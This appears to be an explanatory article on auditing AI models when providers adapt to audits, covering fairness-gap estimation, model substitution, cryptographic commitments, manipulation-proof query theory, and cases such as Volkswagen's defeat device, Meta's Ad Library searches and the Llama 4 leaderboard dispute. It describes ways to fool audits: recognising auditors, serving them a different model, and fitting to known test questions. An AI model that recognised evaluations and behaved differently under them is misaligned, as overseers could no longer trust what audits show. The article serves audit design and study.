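# Auditing AI models when the provider can adapt to the audit

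## What an audit by queries measures and how a provider can adapt to it

An AI audit is an independent check of whether a model meets a stated standard, such as a legal ban on discrimination. Legislators have begun to demand such checks. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for employment decisions. Auditors seldom see the model itself, because companies usually keep its weights and training data secret and offer access through a website or a programming interface (API). The auditor sends inputs and assesses the model from the outputs. Under this arrangement, which researchers call black-box access, the company being audited controls everything the auditor sees.

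That control matters because the company usually knows it is being audited. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. A company that expects to fail can prepare for the questions, give the auditor special answers, or change the model after the audit.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), which opened the theoretical study of such audits, begins with the example of a lender. The lender owns a secret model that approves or refuses loan applications. The lender is the provider, the party whose model is audited. Some papers call the provider the "platform" or "company", and cryptographers call it the "prover". The auditor, which cryptographers call the "verifier", may be a state regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users. Applicants take no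 part in the audit, although the auditor wants to know how the model treats them. The audit set is the set of applications whose outcomes the auditor uses to judge the model.

### The demographic parity gap and its estimate

Most of the research on adaptive providers works with one measure of unfairness, the demographic parity gap. This is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. For a model h, where h(x) = 1 means that applicant x gets the loan, the formula is:

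gap(h) = P(h(x) = 1 | x in group A) − P(h(x) = 1 | x in group B)

If the lender approves 62% of men and 52% of women, the gap is 0.10. The auditor sets a tolerance, say 0.05, and fails the lender if the gap exceeds it in either direction.

Demographic parity is a crude measure because it ignores whether the applicants would have repaid. Equality of opportunity instead compares approval rates only among applicants who deserved approval. The "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses the ratio of the two groups' approval rates rather than the difference. Researchers favour demographic parity because the auditor needs only the decisions, not a record of which ones were right. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider it the easiest measure to manipulate for the same reason, because the lender can raise the disadvantaged group's approval rate by approving more of its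 members, no matter which ones.

An auditor cannot submit every possible application. It draws n applications at random from each group, submits them and takes the difference between the two observed approval rates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value, limits the error. For one group, the chance that the observed rate misses the true rate by 0.025 or more is at most 2·exp(−2·n·0.025²). If neither rate misses by that much, the gap cannot be off by 0.05. Adding up the chances of error for the two groups gives:

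P(estimate off by 0.05 or more) ≤ 4·exp(−0.05²·n / 2)

The right-hand side falls to 5% at n = 2·ln(80) / 0.05², or about 3,506. With 3,506 queries per group, or 7,012 in all, the estimate is therefore within 0.05 of the true gap with 95% confidence. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) relies on a bound of this form.

That figure is sufficient but higher than necessary. The general inequality in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* applies directly to the difference between the two averages, which reduces the requirement to 1,476 queries per group. On either calculation, the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the error. An auditor who wants an error of 0.01 instead of 0.05 needs 25 times as many queries, or nearly 88,000 per group by the earlier calculation.

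All of this assumes that the auditor draws its applications from the population the lender actually serves. Biswas and colleagues show how much this matters by dividing a collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors. Each auditor used its share to estimate how unequally the same language model flagged comments about two groups as toxic, on a scale from −1 to 1. The middle 90% of the estimates spanned 0.14 when the shares were similar and 1.81 when their composition differed strongly. In the second case, many auditors got the direction of the disparity wrong. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error from random sampling, but not the error from sampling the wrong population, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

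### What the estimate covers

Suppose the auditor submits its 7,012 applications and counts 2,174 approvals in group A and 1,823 in group B, which gives an estimated gap of 0.10. This is sound evidence about whatever produced those 7,012 answers, but extending it further requires assumptions that the sampling doesn't support. The auditor has to assume that the same model decides on real customers' applications to apply the estimate to them, and that the lender won't change the model to apply it to next month.

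*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) turns the first of these worries into a formal result. Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair. If the auditor can query only one interface and the provider controls it, any manipulation that reaches the fairness threshold goes undetected. The provider can always return the answers of some fair model, those answers can be consistent with one another, and the auditor has nothing to compare them with. The audit then certifies the interface without examining the service behind it. More queries to the same interface do not help, so the auditor needs an independent second source, such as a record of what ordinary users receive.

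They also distinguish a finding that the system discriminates from a finding that the provider has misrepresented it. A simple pass or fail combines the two, but a provider can misrepresent a fair system, and they argue that the two findings call for different legal responses.

A dishonest provider can hide a disparity by falsifying only a few answers. In a group of n applicants, each altered answer moves the approval rate by 1/n, so hiding an excess gap of d takes about d·n alterations when the groups are equal in size. Godinot and colleagues give the example of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, where two altered answers hide a disparity of 0.01. This example makes cheating look a little too easy, because in so small an audit chance alone moves the estimate by far more than 0.01. In the larger audit, which is a fairer test, the lender can bring its gap from 0.10 down to the tolerance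 of 0.05 by reporting 176 refusals in group B as approvals. This changes 2.5% of its answers and doesn't give any applicant a loan.

### Before, during and after the audit

A provider can adapt at three different times, and a defence that works at one of them may be useless at another.

A provider that knows all or most of an audit's questions in advance can fit its model to them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) observes that many certification schemes use public datasets, and that a company auditing another company's model typically discloses its test data, with no mechanism to make the provider finish the model first. The lender could then train a model that treats the people in the test data evenly, without having to do the same for everyone else. This is hard to catch because applicants and the auditor query the same model, so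 comparing the answers they get reveals no discrepancy. Only applications that the lender has not seen before would expose the adaptation.

During the audit, the provider can recognise the auditor and answer it differently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) describe a platform that runs one model for its users and shows the auditor a second, manipulated one. The platform makes the second model fair on the audit set while changing as few answers as it can, since changing many might arouse suspicion. They imagine a social media company that switches to a lenient moderation model for the audit and goes back to a stricter, possibly biased one afterwards. This only works if the platform can tell which queries come from the auditor, and a dedicated audit account or interface makes them easy to identify. Biswas and colleagues instead assume that the platform cannot single out the audit queries,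 because they come from the auditors' private files and look like ordinary traffic.

After the audit, the provider can deploy a different model. Yan and Zhang built their theory around this case, but they require the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the audit set. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) explain that the auditor could otherwise repeat the queries and notice the change.

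A provider that must keep its model's decisions on the audit set unchanged can still have a great deal of room to change the model's fairness. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) illustrates this with twelve people, six in each group. The audited model gives a favourable decision to four people in one group and two in the other, a gap of 1/3. The company then switches to a model that favours five and one, which widens the gap to 2/3 without changing the decision for anyone in the audit set.

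A provider can have honest reasons to change a model after an audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that owners replace models when markets shift or when a simple method no longer suits their data. A comprehensive audit can take several months, so an honest lender may well have reason to update its model before the audit is finished. Researchers use the term "model substitution" for any case in which a provider serves users a different model from the one that was audited or advertised, whatever the motive.

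| When the provider adapts | What it does | Example with the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | Fits the model to questions it already knows | The auditor announces that it will use a public file of past applicants, and the lender trains its model to treat the people in that file evenly |
| During the audit | Recognises the auditor and answers it differently | Applications from the regulator's account go to a lenient model, all others to the usual one |
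| After the audit | Swaps in a model that agrees on the questions asked | The lender keeps all 7,012 audited decisions and refuses more women who were not in the audit set |

### Hypothesis classes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

One way for auditors to narrow this freedom is to know what kind of model the provider uses. The set of all models the provider might be using is called the hypothesis class. Suppose the lender looks only at yearly income, in whole thousands, and approves everyone at or above some cut-off. The hypothesis class then has one model for each possible cut-off. An auditor who learns that the lender approves an income of 31,000 and refuses one of 30,000 knows the cut-off, and therefore the decision on every other applicant. The lender cannot switch to a different model in the class without changing one of those two answers.

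Now suppose the lender may use any rule, including an arbitrary list of names. The same two answers then settle only those two cases. Theorists describe the remaining uncertainty using the version space and its diameter. The version space is the set of models in the class that match every answer so far, and its diameter is the largest difference in the audited property between any two of them.

Cryptography can constrain the provider in a different way, starting with a commitment, a short published string that fixes a hidden object so that its owner cannot later change it unnoticed. The lender could take its cut-off of 31,000, attach a long random number, run both through a hash function (a public procedure that turns any input into a short scrambled string) and publish the result. Nobody can work out the cut-off from the string, a property called hiding. The random number is needed because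 an outsider could otherwise hash every plausible cut-off and see which one matched. If the lender later reveals the cut-off and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published string. The lender has no practical way to find a second cut-off that yields the same string, a property called binding. A commitment to a large model works in the same way, with the weights in place of the cut-off.

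An auditor cannot learn how the hidden model behaves from a commitment alone. The lender can add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, suppose one player draws a card from a standard pack, keeps it face down, and lays out all 26 black cards from the rest of the pack. The other player then knows that the hidden card is red, but not which red card it is. In an audit, the statement might be that the model behind the published commitment has a gap below 0.05 on a given audit set. Cryptographers have built proof systems that cover neural networks.

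The two devices also work together after the audit. Luck and colleagues describe an insurer whose customers want to be sure that the certified model decides their claims. The insurer supplies a proof with each decision that the committed model produced it, without revealing the model. But a commitment cannot undo anything that happened before the provider made it.

### Where the papers make different assumptions

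Results in this field can look contradictory because papers differ in what they allow the auditor and the provider to do. Three assumptions account for much of the difference in results.

The papers disagree about whether the auditor can repeat a question and hold the provider to its first answer. Yan and Zhang's theory, which Godinot and colleagues extended in 2024, requires the provider to stand by its answers, so a replacement model must give the same answers on the audit set. The 2024 paper also assumes that the answers during the audit come from the provider's real model, which rules out a separate model for the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, in the paper on imperfect sources, object that assuming consistency sidesteps the problem of manipulation. The objection is strong for a declared audit, because a lender that recognises the auditor can store its old answers and replay them.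 A repeated question then exposes a swap only if the lender mistakes it for an ordinary application.

Papers also differ on whether the provider sees all the questions at once. As a worst case, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assumed in 2025 that it does, and that it can identify every one of them as an audit query. A lender that has the whole audit set can work out its own gap on it and then pick the easiest set of answers to alter, whereas a lender that receives applications one by one has to answer each before it knows the rest. Sending all the questions at once also limits the auditor, because it can no longer use each answer to choose the next question. The methods of Yan and Zhang depend on choosing questions this way.

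The methods also differ in how much cooperation they need from the provider. The method of Biswas and colleagues needs only ordinary access to the service. The 2024 method of Godinot and colleagues requires the provider to declare its hypothesis class before the audit. Ajarra and Basu don't require this, but the provider must tell the auditor which class of models it intends to move to. The auditor then looks for models in that class that preserve the audited property. The cryptographic methods require the most cooperation, since the provider has to compute the commitments and proofs. For their 2026 protocol, Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose the procedure as long as the amount of computation is reasonable.

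A journalist or a group of users cannot compel a provider to cooperate and must rely on queries that look like those of ordinary users. A regulator can compel much more, but it usually has to announce itself, so the provider knows who is asking.

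## Documented cases of systems that changed under inspection

The well-documented cases of companies adapting to inspections concern car engines, a database of advertisements, a social network's news feed and a dispute over a leaderboard. Only the last involves the evaluation of a language model.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Early papers on manipulated audits cite Volkswagen's diesel cars as their example. To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application must include results from the agency's published emissions tests. In these tests, the car runs on a set of laboratory rollers called a dynamometer and follows a fixed sequence of speeds called a drive cycle.

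In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on US emissions tests. In 2006, supervisors in its engine department realised that they could not build a diesel engine that met the new US limits on nitrogen oxides and also appealed to customers. Their engineers instead wrote software that recognised the standard drive cycles used in the tests. The car kept within the limits during a test but weakened its emissions controls on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists speed, steering-wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running among the signals the software used.

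Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that each car started in road mode and switched only when it recognised a test. They also made it rely more on steering wheel movement to recognise tests, because nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement. An AI provider that tried to recognise auditors would face a similar trade-off. It would lose whatever it gained from the hidden model if it mistook many customers for auditors, but it would reveal that model to any auditors it failed to recognise.

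Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by testing three cars on the road. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The road tests were the kind of independent second source that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have kept passing them.

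The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. When California's regulator asked for an explanation, Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs without mentioning the software. In March 2015 the regulator approved a range of larger diesel models one day after Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, gave a presentation denying that they had the same problem. Those models had a defeat device too. Volkswagen admitted to the device in its smaller engines only on 3 September 2015, about 18 months after its employees learned of the road results. By then the regulators had threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models, and an employee had defied instructions by telling them that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer.

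Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The case covered about 590,000 cars. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that, a week after issuing its violation notice, the agency announced it would also screen for defeat devices during compliance checks. The settlement also requires Volkswagen to test its cars in use with the type of portable equipment that exposed the cheating.

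### Meta's Ad Library

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs the Ad Library, a public database of advertisements that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to check how well Meta was dealing with scam ads, such as fake investment offers and invented celebrity endorsements. Reuters described Meta's response in an investigation of 31 December 2025, based on internal documents and republished by Carrier Management.

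Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Internal documents estimated that doing this worldwide would cost roughly $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue by blocking advertisers. Meta began a campaign to remove scam ads, but it also worked on what staff called the ads' "prevalence perception". Staff had noticed that regulators used searches of Meta's ad library as a "simple test" of the company's performance. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

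Within a few months the searches found fewer than 100 such ads a week, and then none for four days in a row. A prominent legislator in Japan's ruling party said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. For each country its staff compiled a list of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid the ones Meta had already blocked, and so that any ad that appeared in a new search went through the company's fraud checks again.

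Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the company removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and called it "disingenuous" to suggest that this misleads anyone. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

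Stone is right that the deletions removed real scams. But the regulators were using their searches to judge all the ads on the platforms, and the searches stopped being a fair sample once Meta cleaned up those results in particular. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual keywords find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the regulators find nothing while 95% of the scams continue. The fall in user reports is better evidence of a general improvement, because users come across ads without searching for particular words. However, the figure comes from Meta and doesn't isolate the effect of the Japanese campaign. A regulator could have tested Stone's argument by comparing the results for its usual keywords with the results for new ones.

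The documents also describe how an inspected market can improve at the expense of others. When Taiwan made verification compulsory, Meta found that its systems showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries. Taiwan's fraud figures could therefore fall by more than total fraud did.

The European Commission has since acted against Meta over scam ads, but on different grounds. On 3 December 2026 it made a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess the risk from scam ads or take effective measures to reduce it, such as detecting fake accounts that post these ads in bulk. The announcement contains no finding about the Ad Library searches or about misleading regulators, so it does not confirm the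 Reuters account. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can still reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Research that depended on Facebook's data

Academics who study a platform often rely on the company for data. Social Science One, a research consortium, gave academics access to Facebook data on which web links people viewed, clicked and shared. In September 2021, after researchers had used the data for about two years, Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left out of the US figures everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its US users.

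Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the problem by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published on its most popular posts. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one apparently worried that the company was undermining them on purpose. Facebook apologised and promised corrected data.

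The corrected figures are evidence against sabotage. In an addendum to their paper *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis and found that fake news accounted for 7% of clicks instead of 10%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, at least on this measure. There is also no evidence that Facebook altered the data in response to the research. The case is still relevant to audits because an honest mistake and a deliberate omission can look the same to someone who sees only the company's data. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had also published other figures.

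A more complicated case is a large experiment that academics ran with Meta on Facebook during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users randomly assigned a feed with the newest posts first with users who kept Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm sorts. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the normal feed. The newest-first feed had no significant effect on users' political polarisation over the three-month study.

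But Meta changed the normal feed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to limit false claims of election fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the measures' effect from a separate set of Facebook data. The share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from election day on 3 November until early March. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues had attributed to the algorithm.

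As a rough calculation, if the newest-first feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content, the normal feed contained 59. Without a 24% reduction, the normal feed would have contained about 78, and the difference between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures covered only a little over half of the experiment and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. It could also be larger, because a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the reduction.

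Outsiders still know little about what Meta changed. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) cites a leaked memo from the congressional investigation of the US Capitol attack that describes 12 of the 63 measures. One of them reduced the reach of posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Meta switched it off on 30 November, so the feed changed again before the experiment ended.

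Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results. Their paper cautioned that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but it didn't report the emergency changes. *Science*, which published the study, acknowledged in an editorial that these changes may have affected the study's conclusions, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* recounts. The election gave Meta an obvious reason for the changes, unrelated to the study. Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse Meta of trying to influence the result, but they warn that a company that knows it is being studied could do so, because platforms don't have to register major changes to their algorithms.

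### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone could download. Meta announced that the model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which put it in second place. Visitors to LMArena ask a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site calculates each model's score from these votes.

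Meta earned this score with a different model from the one that people could download. Its announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and a note beneath a chart said that Meta had optimised this version for conversation. Users noticed that its answers on LMArena were longer and chattier than those of the public model. LMArena said publicly that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as providers were expected to, and should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, tightened its rules and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it initially ranked 32nd.

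Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was a version optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then its head of generative AI, also denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. That rumour was unrelated to LMArena's complaint about which model Meta had entered.

Meta had disclosed the difference, but a reader who saw only the ranking could easily have assumed that it applied to the released model. The fall from second to 32nd place is strong evidence that the customisation mattered, though it doesn't settle whether Meta meant to mislead anyone. LMArena could make the comparison because the released model's weights were public. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to test its answers statistically for signs of substitution.

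### Why companies can usually recognise an official audit

Regulators have good reasons to inspect openly. A company is entitled to know what standard it has to meet, and an authority that demands information normally has to identify itself and give its legal grounds. A standard test also lets the authority treat competitors equally and compare their results. The EPA's published drive cycles served these purposes, but Volkswagen's engineers could also use them to work out how to detect when a car was being tested.

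Practical arrangements, such as a dedicated audit account, can reveal an inspection even when nobody announces it. Meta runs the Ad Library, so it could see which search terms people in Japan were using. Independent data would help auditors check what a company gives them, but companies often control access to that data too. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data.

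The EU's newest powers over AI also involve giving the provider notice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate such a model to check whether the provider complies with the law, if the documents it has requested are not sufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

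The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The provider therefore knows that an evaluation is coming and has time to prepare. If the Commission uses only an API the provider has set up for it, the provider can give the evaluators a different model from the one its customers use. Access to the source code allows a closer inspection, but the evaluators still have to confirm that the code and weights they receive are the ones in service. They could start by sending the same questions through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers.

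### What the cases can establish

The cases fit the three times of adaptation only roughly, because a company can adapt at more than one of them.

| Case | When the system changed | How outsiders learned of it | Evidence of intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | During the test | Measurements on the road, then an admission | Volkswagen admitted it |
| Meta Ad Library | Before the regulators' next searches | Internal documents | Documents describe the aim; Meta denies misleading anyone |
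| Llama 4 on LMArena | Before and during the evaluation, through a specially tuned version | Meta's own note and a comparison with the public model | Disputed |
| 2020 Facebook study | During the experiment and after it | Press reports, a leaked memo and separate data | None; the election explains the changes |
| Social Science One | No known change in response to the research | Comparison with other published figures | None; the known effect made Facebook look worse |

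None of these cases clearly shows a provider switching models after an audit, the behavior Yan and Zhang studied. This doesn't mean that such switches are rare. Outsiders would be unlikely to discover one, because the new model would give the same answers to the audit's questions.

The same difficulty prevents anyone from estimating how often companies adapt to audits. The known cases came to light because someone had a second source of evidence, because an employee spoke up, or because documents leaked. Nobody knows how many other cases went unnoticed, or how many audits companies went through without changing anything. Evidence of intent is even rarer, since it usually has to come from inside the company. Volkswagen's road emissions alone did not show intent, and regulators had to press the company for a year and a half to get an admission.

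## Mathematical results: when a set of queries pins down the audited property

An auditor may be unable to catch a provider that switches models after the audit, but it can try to choose queries that limit how much any switch could change the audited property. Yan and Zhang worked out when this is possible for the demographic parity gap. They assume that the hypothesis class is known, that the provider answers truthfully during the audit, and that any later model gives the same answers to the audit queries.

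### The manipulation-proof guarantee

The lender owns a model h from a hypothesis class H, and the auditor knows H but not h. The auditor also knows enough about the population of applicants to calculate the gap of any candidate model, for example by using a large file of applications without decisions.

Once the lender has answered for everyone in the audit set S, the models that remain possible form the version space:

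V = {h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}

These are the models the auditor cannot rule out, and also the models the lender could switch to without contradicting an answer. By shrinking its own uncertainty, the auditor therefore shrinks the lender's freedom. The diameter measures how much of that freedom matters for fairness:

diameter(V) = the largest value of gap(h′) − gap(h″) for any h′ and h″ in V

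An audit is manipulation-proof with error ε if its estimate satisfies

|gap(h′) − estimate| ≤ ε for every h′ in V

and if it achieves this whichever model in H the lender happens to have. The estimate is then accurate for the current model too, since that model belongs to V.

The auditor can check the guarantee from its own records. It calculates the smallest and largest gaps in the version space and, if they are no more than 2ε apart, reports the midpoint. For example, if the gaps range from 0.02 to 0.10, the midpoint of 0.06 is within 0.04 of all of them. This error bound is certain as long as the assumptions hold, whereas a random sample gives an estimate that is only probably close to the truth.

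### Why an accurate random sample can fail

Yan and Zhang show with a simple example that an accurate estimate need not be manipulation-proof. One group has 2n applicants, where n = 1/ε². The model class "shatters" these applicants, meaning that for every subset of them, some model in the class approves exactly that subset. Every model refuses everyone in the other group, so the gap equals the first group's approval rate.

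With ε = 0.05, the group has 800 applicants. Suppose the lender approves 400 of them, and the auditor draws a random sample of 400 applicants and finds 200 approvals. The auditor reports a gap of 0.50, which is exactly right. With a random sample of this size, the estimate is off by more than 0.05 less than 1% of the time.

The lender can now decide the other 400 applications freely. The approval rate could be anywhere from 200/800, or 0.25, if it refuses them all, to 600/800, or 0.75, if it approves them all. The diameter is therefore 0.50, ten times the auditor's target error. To guarantee an error of 0.05, the auditor would have to query at least 720 of the 800 applicants, because the unseen share must not exceed 2ε, or 0.10.

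The sample was representative of the model that existed when the auditor drew it. But the lender chooses the next model afterwards, when it knows which applicants' decisions it must not change.

### Ten queries that identify a cut-off

The outcome is very different if the lender can only choose a cut-off. Suppose 1,023 applicants are ranked by credit score, and the lender approves everyone down to some rank and refuses the rest. It can approve any number of applicants from 0 to 1,023, so the class contains 1,024 models.

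The auditor starts in the middle, with the applicant ranked 512th. A refusal means that the lender approves at most 511 people, and an approval means that it approves at least 512. Either answer leaves 512 possible cut-offs. The auditor then asks about the middle of the remaining range, and so on. If the lender in fact approves the top 300, the audit runs as follows:

| Query | Rank | Answer | Possible numbers of approvals | Cut-offs left |
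|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Refused | 0–511 | 512 |
| 2 | 256 | Approved | 256–511 | 256 |
| 3 | 384 | Refused | 256–383 | 128 |
| 4 | 320 | Refused | 256–319 | 64 |
| 5 | 288 | Approved | 288–319 | 32 |
| 6 | 304 | Refused | 288–303 | 16 |
| 7 | 296 | Approved | 296–303 | 8 |
| 8 | 300 | Approved | 300–303 | 4 |
| 9 | 302 | Refused | 300–301 | 2 |
| 10 | 301 | Refused | 300 | 1 |

After ten queries, only one cut-off fits the answers, so the auditor knows the decision on all 1,023 applicants. The lender cannot change any of these decisions without contradicting an answer or leaving the class. Nine queries would not always be enough, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 512 possibilities. If the auditor picked ten applicants at random, about 180 cut-offs would still fit the answers on average.

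An auditor that only needs to estimate the gap can stop earlier. Suppose one group has 512 members and the other 511. After five queries, the remaining cut-offs differ on at most 31 applicants. Even if all 31 belong to the smaller group, the gap can vary by at most 31/511, or about 0.06. An estimate with an error of at most 0.05 allows the gap to vary by 0.10, so five queries are enough to make that estimate manipulation-proof.

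### The audit as a game

For an arbitrary class there may be no obvious middle to start from. Yan and Zhang therefore define the cost of a version space, which is the number of further queries the auditor needs in the worst case if it plays perfectly:

Cost(V) = 0 if diameter(V) ≤ 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of [max over y of Cost(V[x, y])] otherwise

Here V[x, y] is the set of models in V that give answer y for applicant x. The formula describes a game in which each round the auditor picks an applicant and an adversary picks the answer that will prolong the game most. At least one model in H must fit all the adversary's answers. The game ends when all the remaining models have gaps within 2ε of one another, and the auditor tries to end it in as few rounds as possible.

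In the cut-off example, the top-ranked applicant is a poor first query. The adversary would answer "approved", which rules out only the cut-off that approves nobody, leaving 1,023 others possible. Rank 512 is a good first query because either answer leaves at most half of the cut-offs.

The optimal algorithm follows from the formula. The auditor always asks the question with the lowest worst-case cost, removes the models that do not fit the answer, and reports the midpoint once the diameter is at most 2ε. Whatever the lender answers, each query lowers the remaining cost by at least one, so the audit ends after at most Cost(H) queries.

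Yan and Zhang also prove that no deterministic auditor, meaning one whose next question depends only on the answers so far, can guarantee success with fewer than Cost(H) queries. The adversary can always give an answer that lowers the cost by at most one. After Cost(H) − 1 queries, the cost can therefore still be at least one, which means that two models whose gaps differ by more than 2ε both fit the answers. The auditor would report the same estimate for both, and that estimate would be wrong by more than ε for at least one of them.

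The number of queries the auditor needs depends on how much the gap can vary, not just on how many models there are. Suppose the 1,023 ranked applicants alternate strictly between the two groups. Every cut-off then approves almost equal shares of each group, and the gap never exceeds 0.002 in either direction. The auditor therefore needs no queries and can report a gap of zero without knowing which of the 1,024 cut-offs the lender uses.

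### Random sampling and learning the whole model

Two familiar methods give upper limits on this cost. One is to draw a random sample of applicants large enough that the sample gap is within ε of the true gap for every model in the class at once. Any two models that agree on such a sample have the same sample gap, so their true gaps differ by at most 2ε, which makes the sample manipulation-proof. Yan and Zhang use this argument to show that Cost(H) is at most of the order of ln|H| / ε², where |H| is the number of models in the class.

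The Hoeffding calculation for a single model gave 3,506 queries per group for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. To cover 1,024 models, the auditor divides the permitted chance of error by 1,024, which raises the requirement to 2·ln(80 × 1,024) / 0.05², or about 9,051. That is only 2.6 times as many queries for a much stronger guarantee, provided the population is that large. If the lender can treat 800 applicants in any combination, the class has 2⁸⁰⁰ models, and the same formula gives about 447,000 queries. That bound is useless, because the auditor could query all 800 applicants.

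The auditor can also estimate the gap by trying to learn the lender's entire model, but the learned model must be very accurate if one group is small. If it disagrees with the real model on a share α of all applicants, and the smaller group makes up a share p of them, the estimated gap can be wrong by as much as α/p. When the smaller group is 20% of applicants, the two models can disagree on at most 1% of all applicants if the auditor wants to guarantee an error of at most 0.05.

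Learning can still take far fewer queries than random sampling, because the auditor can skip any applicant whose decision follows from earlier answers. The CAL algorithm, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, does this by querying only applicants on whom the remaining models disagree. Yan and Zhang prove that Cost(H) is at most of the order of θ·ln|H|·ln(1/ε). The disagreement coefficient θ compares the share of applicants still in dispute with how close the remaining models are to the real one.

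For cut-offs, θ is about 2. Models that differ from the real cut-off on at most 1% of applicants can disagree only about people just above or below it, who make up about 2% of the population. If the lender can make any combination of decisions about 800 applicants, θ can reach 800. For each applicant, some model differs from the real one on that person alone, so even models that are almost identical to the real one can, taken together, disagree about every applicant.

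When θ is small, learning has a large advantage at high precision. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 requires 25 times as many queries under the random-sampling limit, but only about 1.5 times as many under the learning limit.

### Why the optimal algorithm is impractical

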